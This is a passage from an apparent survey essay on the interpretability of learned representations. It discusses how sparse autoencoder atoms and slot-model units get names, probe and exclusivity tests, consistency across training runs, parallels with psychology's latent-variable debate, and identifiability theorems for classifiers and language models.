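Even a theorem that leaves no residual symmetry does not establish what a unit means. Xi and Bloem-Reddy construct models with this property, in which every observation has exactly one possible code. In one construction, the designer fixes the distribution of the hidden variables in advance and uses a monotone network of a particular form as the generator. Every statement about such a code passes the invariance rule, including "coordinate 2 is above 0.7", but that does not establish what coordinate 2 represents. The construction works for any choice of distribution, so two designers who choose differently would each get a unique code, and the two codes would differ.

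The theorems contain only $x$, $z$ and $f$, so they don't determine what to name each unit. Suppose a dictionary has one atom for French text and one for German. Swapping the words "French" and "German" in its description changes none of the equations, so no proof from those equations can establish which atom is which.

Calling an atom "French text" is a factual claim about the inputs that activate it, and the claim can be wrong. Stevens's remark that "the naming of things is an arbitrary business" is true of an atom's number, such as 12.

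*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction, using principal component analysis as its example. The method finds the directions in which data vary most, which are well defined but often lack a clear interpretation. The paper separates the question of whether a factor can be interpreted at all from that of what it means to people. Identifiability helps with the first question, but answering the second requires additional information, such as concept labels, metadata or notes on the conditions under which the data arose.

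In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) say that a person's names for their own concepts carry over to learned units only if the units and concepts are suitably aligned. A representation can separate all its factors and still lack this alignment. In their example, the concept "intraepithelial" may be essential for explaining a prediction to a doctor but means nothing to most patients, so a unit that recovered it would be interpretable to the doctor but not to those patients.

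### Evidence that can fix a name

Interpreters usually begin with the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, but Peng and colleagues' results show why a few examples can mislead. In an SAE with 4,096 atoms, one atom is active on a list of mathematical transforms, a question about data transformation, a description of an electrical transformer, and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons (characters from the *Transformers* films). The label "mathematical transforms" would fit the first two texts but not the others. In their largest SAE, separate atoms respond to the electrical device and to the films.

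With labels, an interpreter can check a name on many inputs. If the colour of every object is known, the interpreter can train a *probe*, a small model that predicts colour from the contents of a slot. The slot theorem guarantees that a function from the slot to the colour exists, and the labels make it possible to find it. The name "colour" then describes the function the probe has learned, and no single coordinate has to encode colour by itself.

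A probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about what a unit represents than it appears. Yao and colleagues show this with two causally related variables. Suppose a unit tracks a text's formality exactly and nothing else, and that sentence length equals formality plus random noise with a tenth of formality's variance. The unit then predicts sentence length with an $R^2$ of $1/1.1 = 0.91$. A researcher with labels only for sentence length would probably name the unit "sentence length".

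Yao and colleagues propose testing *exclusivity* instead. For each labelled variable, the test checks whether the unit still depends on that variable when all the others are held fixed. In the example, formality alone determines the unit's value, so the unit does not depend on sentence length once formality is fixed, and the test rejects "sentence length" as a name for the unit. Their score, T-MEX, counts how many of these results differ from what the intended reading of the unit implies.

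A simulation compared the two kinds of evidence using three related variables and a unit meant to measure only $Z_1$. One version of the unit was fully trained, one was undertrained, and a third was deliberately spoiled by mixing $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ into the trained unit. The results are averages over 50 simulated datasets.

| Unit | $R^2$ for $Z_1$ | $R^2$ for $Z_2$ | $R^2$ for $Z_3$ | Wrong test results out of 3 |
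|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 | 0.12 |
| Undertrained | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 | 1.18 |
| Mixed on purpose | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 | 2.00 |

The clean unit predicts $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ better than the mixed unit does, although only the mixed unit contains them. The slot identifiability score of Brady and colleagues subtracts the best $R^2$ for another variable. Doing that here would give the clean unit 0.20 and the mixed unit 0.28, which is the wrong order. The exclusivity test ranks the units correctly. The clean unit's 0.12 is close to the 0.1 false alarms expected from two tests at the 5% level.

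A second experiment used models that detected grooming in videos of ants, some of which had been exposed to a pathogen. Yao and colleagues found that, among models with an accuracy above 80%, those that passed the exclusivity test gave significantly less biased estimates of how exposure affects grooming ($p = 0.0047$). The test therefore detected errors that the accuracy threshold missed.

The test requires the true value of every relevant variable for each input, so it can reject only those rival names for which someone has labels. Training units on labels from the start doesn't guarantee clean meanings either, because Marconato and colleagues note that information about one concept can still leak into the unit for another.

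Interventions on the input can separate variables that always occur together in the available data. To test whether the name "French text" fits an atom, one can keep the text in French while changing its topic, length and use of accents. If the name is right, the atom should stay active, and translating the text into German should switch it off. Marconato and colleagues define the separation of factors with the same kind of test. They fix one factor, intervene to change the others, and measure how much the unit's activation changes in the worst case.

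An interpreter can rule out one of two names for a unit only if an available intervention distinguishes them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares this to distinguishing two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Likewise, testing whether a unit represents sentiment or topic requires inputs in which one changes and the other doesn't.

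The paper also warns against assuming that a suitable human concept exists. Topic models group words that tend to occur together, and people who label their output can give convincing names to arbitrary clusters. A unit that a theorem recovers might correspond to no existing word, and the paper suggests that describing it could then require a new one.

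## What agreement between independently trained dictionaries shows

With synthetic activations, a researcher knows the true atoms and can check whether an SAE has found them. In a language model's activations, the true atoms are unknown, and the sparse linear model may not describe the activations at all. Researchers therefore train several SAEs on the same network and compare them. If the activations have a unique sparse dictionary and every run finds it, the runs must agree up to the residual symmetry, so disagreement beyond that symmetry can reveal some failures.

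### Matching two dictionaries

Atoms have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their atoms, usually by cosine similarity. The simplest procedure pairs each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several atoms can then have the same partner. If one run has two near-copies of an atom for French text and the other run has only one, both copies are matched to that one atom and the comparison misses the difference. One-to-one matching prevents this, and the Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

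A threshold then determines which pairs count as the same atom, and 0.7 is a common choice. Chance rarely produces a cosine this high. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. But 0.7 allows an angle of 45.6 degrees. An equal blend of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them, so an atom for blue squares could count as a match for "blue" or for "square". Two atoms can also both match a third at this threshold and still be perpendicular to each other.

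Two SAEs with similar atoms can still activate different ones on the same input, and cosines between atoms don't measure this difference in the codes. To compare when atoms are active, researchers can run both SAEs on the same texts and correlate the activation strengths of each pair of atoms, one from each SAE. This also works for SAEs trained on two different networks, whose atoms have no meaningful cosine because the activation spaces have unrelated axes.

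### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random initial weights differed. To pair atoms between the two SAEs, they ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the atoms and once on the rows of the encoder matrix, where each row computes one atom's strength. They counted an atom as shared if both matchings paired it with the same atom in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

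By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their atoms. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same figure. For SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the shared proportion was 30%.

The share of atoms without a counterpart in another run falls only slowly as runs are added. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's atoms still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement fell when the SAEs had more atoms or a higher $k$, and rose with longer training.

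Many of the unmatched atoms look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each atom, then scored how well the description predicted which texts activate it. One atom responded to articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91, well above the average of 0.72. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.27, and was described as responding to punctuation and short connecting words. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a second run would find the same atom.

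Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs, and they measure it by the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac1n \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\big(a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all pairings of the $n$ atoms. TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms reached about 0.80 on Pythia-160M.

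This result is closer to the 42% than it looks, because it is an average cosine and the 42% is a share. If a third of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had cosines just below 0.7, the average would still be 0.80. Song and colleagues also report that 83% of the pairs have cosines above 0.58. Together with the average, their breakdown of pairs by cosine range implies that between about half and 83% exceed 0.7. Their runs probably did agree more than those of Paulo and Belrose, but Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match.

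The SAEs of Song and colleagues also had half as many atoms, which tends to raise agreement, and came from a different part of the network. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each architecture and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 reflects a favourable choice of settings. However, they trained on only 500 million tokens, which tends to lower agreement.

It remains unclear which SAE architecture produces the most consistent dictionaries. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a penalty on code strength agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. On Pythia, Song and colleagues found TopK and a close variant the most consistent of seven designs, though they note that their standard SAE had many rarely active atoms, which lower its average. The ranking may depend on the network and on how well each design has been tuned, so neither result is a good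 reason to trust one architecture in general.

### Common atoms agree best

In both studies, dictionaries agreed more on atoms that were often active, although some of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched atoms were often active too. In the TopK runs of Song and colleagues, atoms active between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners. The average was 0.84 for the large middle group and 0.96 for the 33 most common atoms. An overall score of 0.80 is therefore a poor guide to how well a rare atom is matched, and an interpreter could care about a rare atom.

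However, frequent atoms are not necessarily the best ones to interpret. Zhang and Wang (2026) compared hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and reported that the atoms with the largest share of the total activation are less interpretable and more redundant than others. The ten most frequent atoms accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input.

Song and colleagues used synthetic data to check whether runs that agree more with each other also recover the true atoms better. The table gives average cosine similarities for TopK SAEs.

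| True atoms | Atoms in the SAE | Match with the truth | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With the right number of atoms, the scores for agreement between runs and for matching the true atoms rise together during training. With twice that number, each run learns good versions of the true atoms, but the learned dictionaries differ from run to run. Song and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates, because several learned atoms resemble each true one and different runs have different sets of them. The score for matching the true atoms counts only the best 80 of the 160 learned atoms, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an atom picked at random is a true one.

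The last row is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems. In a version of this experiment with 20-dimensional activations, the match with the ground truth was 0.742, but a random direction in 20 dimensions has an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 random atoms. A high cosine is much stronger evidence in a real network, where activations have hundreds of dimensions.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

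An SAE's designer chooses its size, so atoms that depend on size are hard to regard as parts of the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms. It calls a set of units *canonical* if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be split into smaller parts.

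Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding atoms to it from a larger one. If an added atom improves the reconstruction, it contains information the smaller SAE lacks. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represents that information, and the addition counts it twice. Atoms whose nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction.

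Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below this threshold for cosine similarity with the atoms of the smallest SAE. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had cosines of only about 0.3. On text that activates this atom, the smallest SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the new atoms to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so it was missing information and not just describing it coarsely.

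The other atoms in the larger SAE resemble atoms in the smaller SAE, but often not one to one. One reason is feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an atom for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, separate atoms respond to letters, digits and encoded plain text within base64.

They also found atoms in larger SAEs that resembled several atoms in a smaller one. Suppose a small SAE has three atoms for colours and three for shapes, and so uses two atoms to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine atoms, one for each combination, and use only one. Sparsity favours the nine, although they add no new concepts. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues rules out such sparser alternatives because it assumes exact reconstruction and strengths that vary separately. Trained SAEs reconstruct with some error, so they may still learn the combined atoms as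 an approximation.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE that treats the atoms of another SAE as its data. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 atoms of a large SAE from an average of about four of its own 2,304 atoms. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

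The meta-SAE's atoms also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the idea that large SAEs combine the atoms of small ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms it was reconstructing. The unexplained variance could include something specific to Einstein that none of the parts provides.

Leask and colleagues report that 94% of atoms had a match above 0.7 between runs of equal size. Their SAEs used a penalty on code strength and were mostly smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that both properties are associated with higher agreement. Atoms can therefore be stable across runs at one size and still be replaced at another. Most of the uniqueness theorems assume the right size, so this doesn't contradict them, but high agreement at one size can't establish that the size is right.

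### A prediction for dictionaries that are too small

Peng and colleagues explain these disagreements differently. They assume that the network has a true dictionary, probably far larger than any SAE. According to their *recovery principle*, an SAE finds the most common atoms in that dictionary, and a larger SAE also finds rarer ones.

Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which true atom $i$ is active, and number the $M$ atoms from the most to the least common. For a learned dictionary with $m < M$ atoms, the *tail mass*

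$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M$$

adds up the frequencies of the atoms that would be left out if the dictionary contained the $m$ most common ones. Theorem 2 guarantees recovery of atom $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some learned atom points in nearly the same direction and is active, above some threshold, on nearly the same inputs. One can demand any accuracy short of perfection, at the price of a larger $C$.

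The theorem assumes that the learned dictionary's average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that its limit on active atoms equals the true number $K$. Both dictionaries must satisfy the lower restricted isometry condition. Every input must use exactly $K$ true atoms, whose strengths vary over a full range. Whenever one atom is active, each of the others must have at least a fixed chance of being inactive, which rules out pairs that always occur together.

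A dictionary of the $m$ most common true atoms makes errors only on inputs that use a rarer atom, and the fraction of such inputs is at most the tail mass $T(m)$. The best possible average error is therefore at most a constant times $T(m)$. If atom $i$ is active much more often than that, a near-optimal dictionary must accurately reconstruct most inputs that use $i$.

It remains to show that good reconstruction implies the right atoms. A learned dictionary could use different atoms for different inputs, even when those inputs share one true support. Restricted isometry limits this, because nearby activations must have similar codes. Peng and colleagues use this to find a small region in which the same $K$ learned atoms are always active. Those atoms must span nearly the same subspace as the true support, and intersecting such subspaces isolates single atoms, as in the earlier uniqueness proofs.

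The theorem is a weak guarantee. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is about $p_1/m$, and even with $C = 1$ the theorem covers only the 64 most common atoms in a dictionary of 4,096. If frequencies fall as $1/i$, as word frequencies roughly do, it covers none once $M$ exceeds about $2.7m$. The actual constant is also enormous. For $K = 32$, a key lemma requires a squared error below $10^{-3000}$. Simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms, so the principle may well hold far beyond what they have proved.

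Parents and children violate the condition on pairs, so the recovery theorem for them uses a different model and guarantees only their patterns of activity. In this model, each parent atom has two children, and exactly one of them is active when the parent is. The parent must be common enough relative to the tail mass beyond the first $\lfloor m/3 \rfloor$ families, where $m$ is divided by three because each family needs three atoms.

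### Tests on two embedding models

The principle predicts that atoms in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, and that SAEs trained on two different sets of texts will share the atoms common in both. It also predicts that a large enough SAE will have separate atoms for parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested this on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms, and raised $k$ from 32 for the smallest to 128 for the largest.

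For the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match with cosine above 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. When matches were measured by correlation between strengths instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Common atoms were again more likely to persist. Far more atoms persisted than one would expect if larger SAEs simply replaced every broad atom with narrow ones.

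Peng and colleagues' result is compatible with the many new atoms that Leask and colleagues found, because a dictionary can keep most of its atoms as it grows and still add many more. Peng and colleagues asked how much of a smaller dictionary survives in a larger one, whereas Leask and colleagues asked how much of a larger dictionary already exists in a smaller one.

The threshold is loose enough that some surviving atoms may be blends. If an atom in the small SAE were an equal blend of two perpendicular atoms, it would count as persistent if the larger SAEs contained either of the two. Peng and colleagues also matched the small SAE with each larger one separately, so the larger SAEs' atoms need not match each other. A stricter threshold of 0.9, for example, would allow angles of up to 26 degrees and exclude such blends.

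One experiment compared SAEs with 16,384 atoms trained on the full collection of texts and on four other selections. One selection contained only datasets built from Wikipedia, and another excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of training sets, compared with at most 15% of principal components (median 1%).

The comparison is evidence that SAE atoms depend less on the training texts than principal components do. But principal components are a weak baseline, because a slight change in the data can mix components that have similar variances. Comparing SAEs trained on the same texts with different seeds would be more informative, because it would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the texts.

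### When parent atoms disappear and return

To study parent and child concepts, Peng and colleagues used labelled hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and biological species. For each label, they chose the SAE atom that matched it best on one part of the data, then scored that atom on another part. At every level of the hierarchies, one of the two largest SAEs had the highest average score.

Some parent atoms disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones. The table shows the fraction of inputs with each two-letter prefix that activated the Gemini SAE's atom for words starting with "a".

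| Atoms in the SAE | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.877 | 0.993 |
| 2,048 | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.388 |
| 131,072 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.980 |

Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of atoms an SAE devotes to a family of related concepts. Suppose the true dictionary has atoms for pets, dogs and cats, and that every pet in the data is a dog or a cat. If the SAE has one atom for this family, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little of "dog" and "cat", and it is active for every pet. If it has two, the best choice is one atom for "pet plus dog" and another for "pet plus cat", so no atom is active for all pets. It needs three atoms to represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. On this account, feature splitting occurs at intermediate sizes and disappears in larger SAEs.

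But the SAEs in the table differ in $k$ as well as size, with $k = 32$ for the two smaller ones and $k = 128$ for the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same $k$ as the largest, the parent no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active atoms. This fits their theory, which assumes the right $k$, and the pet example, because "pet plus dog" needs one active atom where the true dictionary needs two. It also means the return of the "a" atom is not evidence that size alone makes parents reappear.

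The same explanation could apply to the combinations found by Leask and colleagues. Their largest GPT-2 SAE was 128 times the size of their smallest, but the average number of active atoms stayed between 35 and 44. If the network uses more atoms than that on a typical input, a large SAE would benefit from combining them and would have room for the combinations. Retraining those SAEs with more active atoms and repeating the meta-SAE analysis would test this.

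Paulo and Belrose found, however, that runs with different seeds agreed less when $k$ was higher. If the main problem were that $k$ was too small, raising it should have increased agreement. Perhaps $k$ was already too large for the layer they studied, since an excessive $k$ leaves atom directions undetermined. Or perhaps the true dictionary that Peng and colleagues assume doesn't exist in that layer.

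The choice of network also matters. An embedding model's output summarises a whole text for uses such as search, whereas an inner layer of a language model holds intermediate results for each token. Sparse topics could therefore describe embeddings well but inner layers poorly. Peng and colleagues suggest testing inner layers next.

### Disagreement counts for more than agreement

If two SAEs disagree by more than the residual symmetry allows, they can't both have recovered the same complete dictionary. For example, two matched atoms that are 60 degrees apart can't both be less than 30 degrees from the same true atom. Either the activations have no unique sparse dictionary, or at least one SAE failed to find it because of its size, $k$ or training, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

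Disagreement between runs does not show that a particular unmatched atom is false. If the true dictionary has a million atoms and each SAE has room for only 16,000, two runs could correctly recover different rare atoms. The 42% found by Paulo and Belrose is strong evidence against the claim that each run recovers all the network's features, but weaker evidence against any one recovered atom.

Agreement is weaker evidence that the learned units are correct, because all the runs may make the same mistake. Principal component analysis is an extreme example. Running it twice on the same data gives the same components up to sign whenever their variances differ, so it would score 1, the maximum, on the measure of Song and colleagues. Hardly anyone would conclude that the components are the network's true features. Likewise, if a penalty on code strength favours an absorbed music atom that is inactive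 on jazz, well-trained SAEs with that penalty will agree on the wrong atom.

Similar descriptions of matched atoms don't show that the descriptions are correct. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how alike these descriptions were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.71. This shows that atoms pointing in similar directions get similar labels, but two runs that share a mistaken atom would get similar labels too. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that recurrence across runs doesn't by itself validate an atom's meaning.

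Agreement is more persuasive when the runs have less in common. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group find matching atoms across the layers of a Gemma model. Using different seeds removes that source of agreement, but the runs can still share errors that come from the size, the value of $k$, the penalty or the training texts. An atom that still appears when all of these change is much less likely to be an artifact of the design, though it could still reflect the sparse linear form that all SAEs share. Controls with randomly initialised networks address part of that concern.

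Comparing SAEs trained on different networks is a harder test. Peng and colleagues compared their largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, and about 11,000 of the 131,072 atoms matched at a correlation of 0.7, or 27,000 at 0.5. The matches include atoms for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code. Quirks of one network can't easily explain such matches, but they could still come from patterns in the training texts. For example, if trees and sidewalks always appeared together, SAEs on both networks could learn the same merged atom.

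## When a recovered unit can be read as a variable of the world

To claim that a slot represents the cup on the table, one needs an identifiability theorem and four premises:

1. The process that produced the images belongs to the class of generators that the theorem covers.
2. The trained model is close to the optimum that the theorem describes.
3. The claim stays true under every transformation in the residual symmetry.
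4. What the theorem counts as an object is what the reader of the claim means by one.

The same list works for atoms, with activations in place of images and features in place of objects.

### What data can test

Anyone can check the premise about residual symmetry on paper. The premise about the optimum is partly measurable. The slot objectives have a minimum of zero, so the remaining loss shows how far training has to go, although the exact theorems don't bound how much mixing a given loss allows. For an SAE on real activations, nobody knows the minimum loss, so an error of 0.15 might be nearly optimal or far from it.

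Data can refute the premise about the generator but can't confirm it. A model's failure on unseen combinations of objects counts against the premise, but a good fit is also compatible with generators outside the assumed class. Nelson and colleagues give an example from contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. A theorem for this method assumes that the true hidden variables of the altered copies scatter evenly in all directions around those of the original. Checking this requires knowing those variables, which researchers do when they write their own renderer but not when they use photographs.

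Measuring the model cannot establish that the theorem's notion of an object matches the reader's. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning*, point out that what people count as an object often depends on the task or on a choice of hierarchy. A driver may treat a car as one object, while a mechanic may treat each wheel as a separate object.

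### A cup and saucer never seen apart

Suppose every image shows a cup standing on a saucer. The pair has one position $p$, and the cup's colour $c$ and the saucer's colour $s$ vary separately. We can describe these scenes as one object with the properties $(p, c, s)$, or as two objects, $(p_1, c)$ and $(p_2, s)$, that always have $p_1 = p_2$. Both descriptions produce the same images with the same probabilities. A model with one slot of three numbers can fit the images perfectly, and so can a model with two slots of two numbers each. In both models, each pixel depends on a single slot, except at the border where the cup covers the saucer.

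Under the slot theorem of Brady and colleagues, the cup and saucer are one object. The cup's pixels depend on $p$ and $c$, so they have rank 2, and the saucer's pixels depend on $p$ and $s$, so they also have rank 2. Together they have rank 3, which is less than 2 + 2, so the two groups of pixels share information and belong to the same object. Describing them as two objects would violate the theorem's requirement that every combination of properties be possible. If the images also showed the same cups away from their saucers, the scenes would have four free numbers, the combined rank would equal 2 + 2, and the cup and saucer would be two objects under the theorem.

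So the first three premises can hold while the fourth fails. Most people call the cup an object because they know that someone could lift it off the saucer. The data contain no scenes where this happens, so even a perfect fit can't show whether there is one object or two. This matters to a robot that plans with the one-slot model, which has no code for a lifted cup. The merged "sidewalktree" atom has the same cause. A model can also split what people consider one object, as with the radio whose status light counts as a separate object.

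### The dispute over latent variables in psychology

Psychologists have argued about such inferences for much longer. Factor analysis, which Spearman introduced in 1904, explains the correlations between test scores using *latent variables*, such as intelligence, which nobody observes directly. With these variables held fixed, the scores should be independent.

The oldest difficulty is rotation, which arose earlier with the voice and the piano. If verbal ability $V$ and numerical ability $N$ explain the correlations between test scores, then so do a general ability, $(V+N)/\sqrt2$, and a leaning towards words over numbers, $(V-N)/\sqrt2$. One psychologist could report two separate abilities and another general intelligence, and the correlations would support both equally well.

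Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, ask whether a latent variable has to exist if a model containing it fits the data. They cite an example in which people toss coins and a researcher treats the results as answers to test questions. The data fit the Rasch model perfectly. In this standard model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability and the question's difficulty, so the model can fit the coin tosses by assigning everyone the same ability.

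They also cite a theorem that for any three yes-or-no questions that the same people answer, some latent variable accounts for the answers. One such variable is the list of a person's three answers. Once the list is fixed, the answers no longer vary, so they can't be correlated.

Even if a latent variable exists, a good fit may not show what kind of variable it is. Factor analysis uses only means, variances and covariances, and a model with five continuous factors can match these just as well as a model with six types of people. In the simplest case, with one factor against two types, a variable that sorts people into two equal groups, coded $+1$ and $-1$, has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian variable that places them on a continuous scale.

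Realists and instrumentalists disagree about how to interpret a well-fitting latent variable, such as intelligence in a model of test answers. A *realist* holds that intelligence exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that it causes the answers. An *instrumentalist* treats it as a tool for predicting or summarising data. An *operationalist* goes further and equates it with the test score.

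Borsboom and colleagues argue that the way psychologists use latent-variable models only makes sense for a realist. If intelligence were the score on a particular test, two tests with different questions would measure two different things. Adaptive tests, which give people different questions and place them on one scale, would then be meaningless. An instrumentalist also can't explain why the weights in the score should come from a latent-variable model and not from another formula. Finally, estimation presupposes a true value, because without one an estimate of John's intelligence couldn't be wrong.

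These arguments give good reason to think that anyone who estimates a latent variable is committed to its existence. They are not evidence that it exists, and Borsboom and colleagues don't claim they are, holding only that a model's fit can support the hypothesis of a latent variable but can't prove it. An instrumentalist could accept these arguments and stop talking about estimation. The dispute continues, and Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) complains that a prominent personality psychologist had recently compared latent variables to the Easter bunny.

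The same choice arises for learned units. An SAE's encoder computes a code for any activation, just as any test yields a score, so the codes alone are not evidence of hidden features. Anyone who says that training has "recovered" a feature is taking the realist's side. An instrumentalist could use an atom to detect French text and judge it by its error rate, without needing an identifiability theorem.

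Borsboom and colleagues limit their claim to differences between people. A latent variable that explains those differences doesn't necessarily cause anything within one person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, later discussed the objection that any such cause must act within the individual. Learned units raise a similar question. A slot model trained on separate images learns from differences between scenes, but the claim "moving this cup would change this slot" is about a single scene. The slot theorems connect the two by assuming that one generator renders every scene, including the altered one.

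### From class labels to hidden variables

The dictionary theorems cover only the relation between activation and code, so reading an atom as a variable of the world takes one more step than reading a slot that way. Another group of theorems is meant to connect the activation to the world by assuming that hidden concepts generate the network's training data.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove such a result for ordinary classifiers. They assume that each image has a hidden vector $z$ on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and that each class $c$ has a central vector $v_c$ on the same sphere. The hidden vectors of a class's images cluster around $v_c$ with density proportional to $e^{\kappa \langle v_c, z\rangle}$, where $\langle v_c, z\rangle$ is the inner product and a larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster.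 They also assume that the function generating images from $z$ is continuous and gives different images for different $z$, and that there are at least $d+1$ classes, whose central vectors span the space.

The network has an encoder $f$ with $d$ outputs and a linear classifier with one weight vector $w_c$ per class. If training reaches the global minimum of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the theorem guarantees that $f(x)$ is a linear function of $z$.

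If the classes are equally common, the proof idea takes only a few lines. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of class $c$ against class $a$ are $\kappa\langle v_c - v_a, z\rangle$. A classifier with the lowest possible cross-entropy must give the same log-odds, so

$$\beta\,\langle w_c - w_a,\, f(x)\rangle = \kappa\,\langle v_c - v_a,\, z\rangle \quad \text{for every class } c,$$

where $\beta$ is a scale factor that the network learns. The differences $v_c - v_a$ span the whole space, so these equations determine $z$ as a linear function of $f(x)$. Both have $d$ numbers, and the map between them is invertible.

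The main objection is that the proof recovers only variables that affect the odds between classes, and it assumes the data are generated so that every hidden variable does. In real tasks, many variables reveal nothing about the class. In dSprites, an image dataset of simple shapes, every shape occurs at every position, so a perfect shape classifier could discard position. Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless found that a linear readout from their convolutional shape classifier predicted horizontal position with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.92 from the raw pixels. This is evidence that classifiers keep more information than they need, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

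The sphere is also a questionable model of the world. Reizinger and colleagues concede that the set of an object's possible orientations has a different shape. In simulations that followed their assumptions, with 100 classes and 1,000 samples, the share of variance recovered fell from 99.8% with 5 hidden dimensions to 82.1% with 20. They also tested two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Linear readouts did better than chance at predicting most of the factors that human annotators had marked, such as whether an object's texture was unusual. The researchers acknowledge that these factors are probably not the true hidden variables. Some of them, such as brightness, could be read even from raw pixels or an untrained network.

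If the assumptions did hold, the theorem would support the claim that a linear readout can find a hidden variable, but it would not support any claim about a single unit, because $f(x)$ and $z$ may differ by any invertible linear map. A dictionary theorem couldn't remove this ambiguity, because it needs codes with few active atoms. The hidden vectors here fill the whole sphere, and almost none has a zero entry.

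### From next-token prediction to concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make a similar argument for language models. They assume that a combination $c$ of discrete concept values, such as French and past tense, generates both the context $x$ and the next token $y$:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\, p(y \mid c)\, p(c).$$

The concepts may depend on each other in any way, but once they are fixed, the context has no further influence on the next token. This is a strong assumption. After "Los", the next word is often "Angeles", so the concepts would have to include details about the exact wording.

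Their theorem relates the model's final representation $f(x)$ to the probabilities of the concept combinations:

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b.$$

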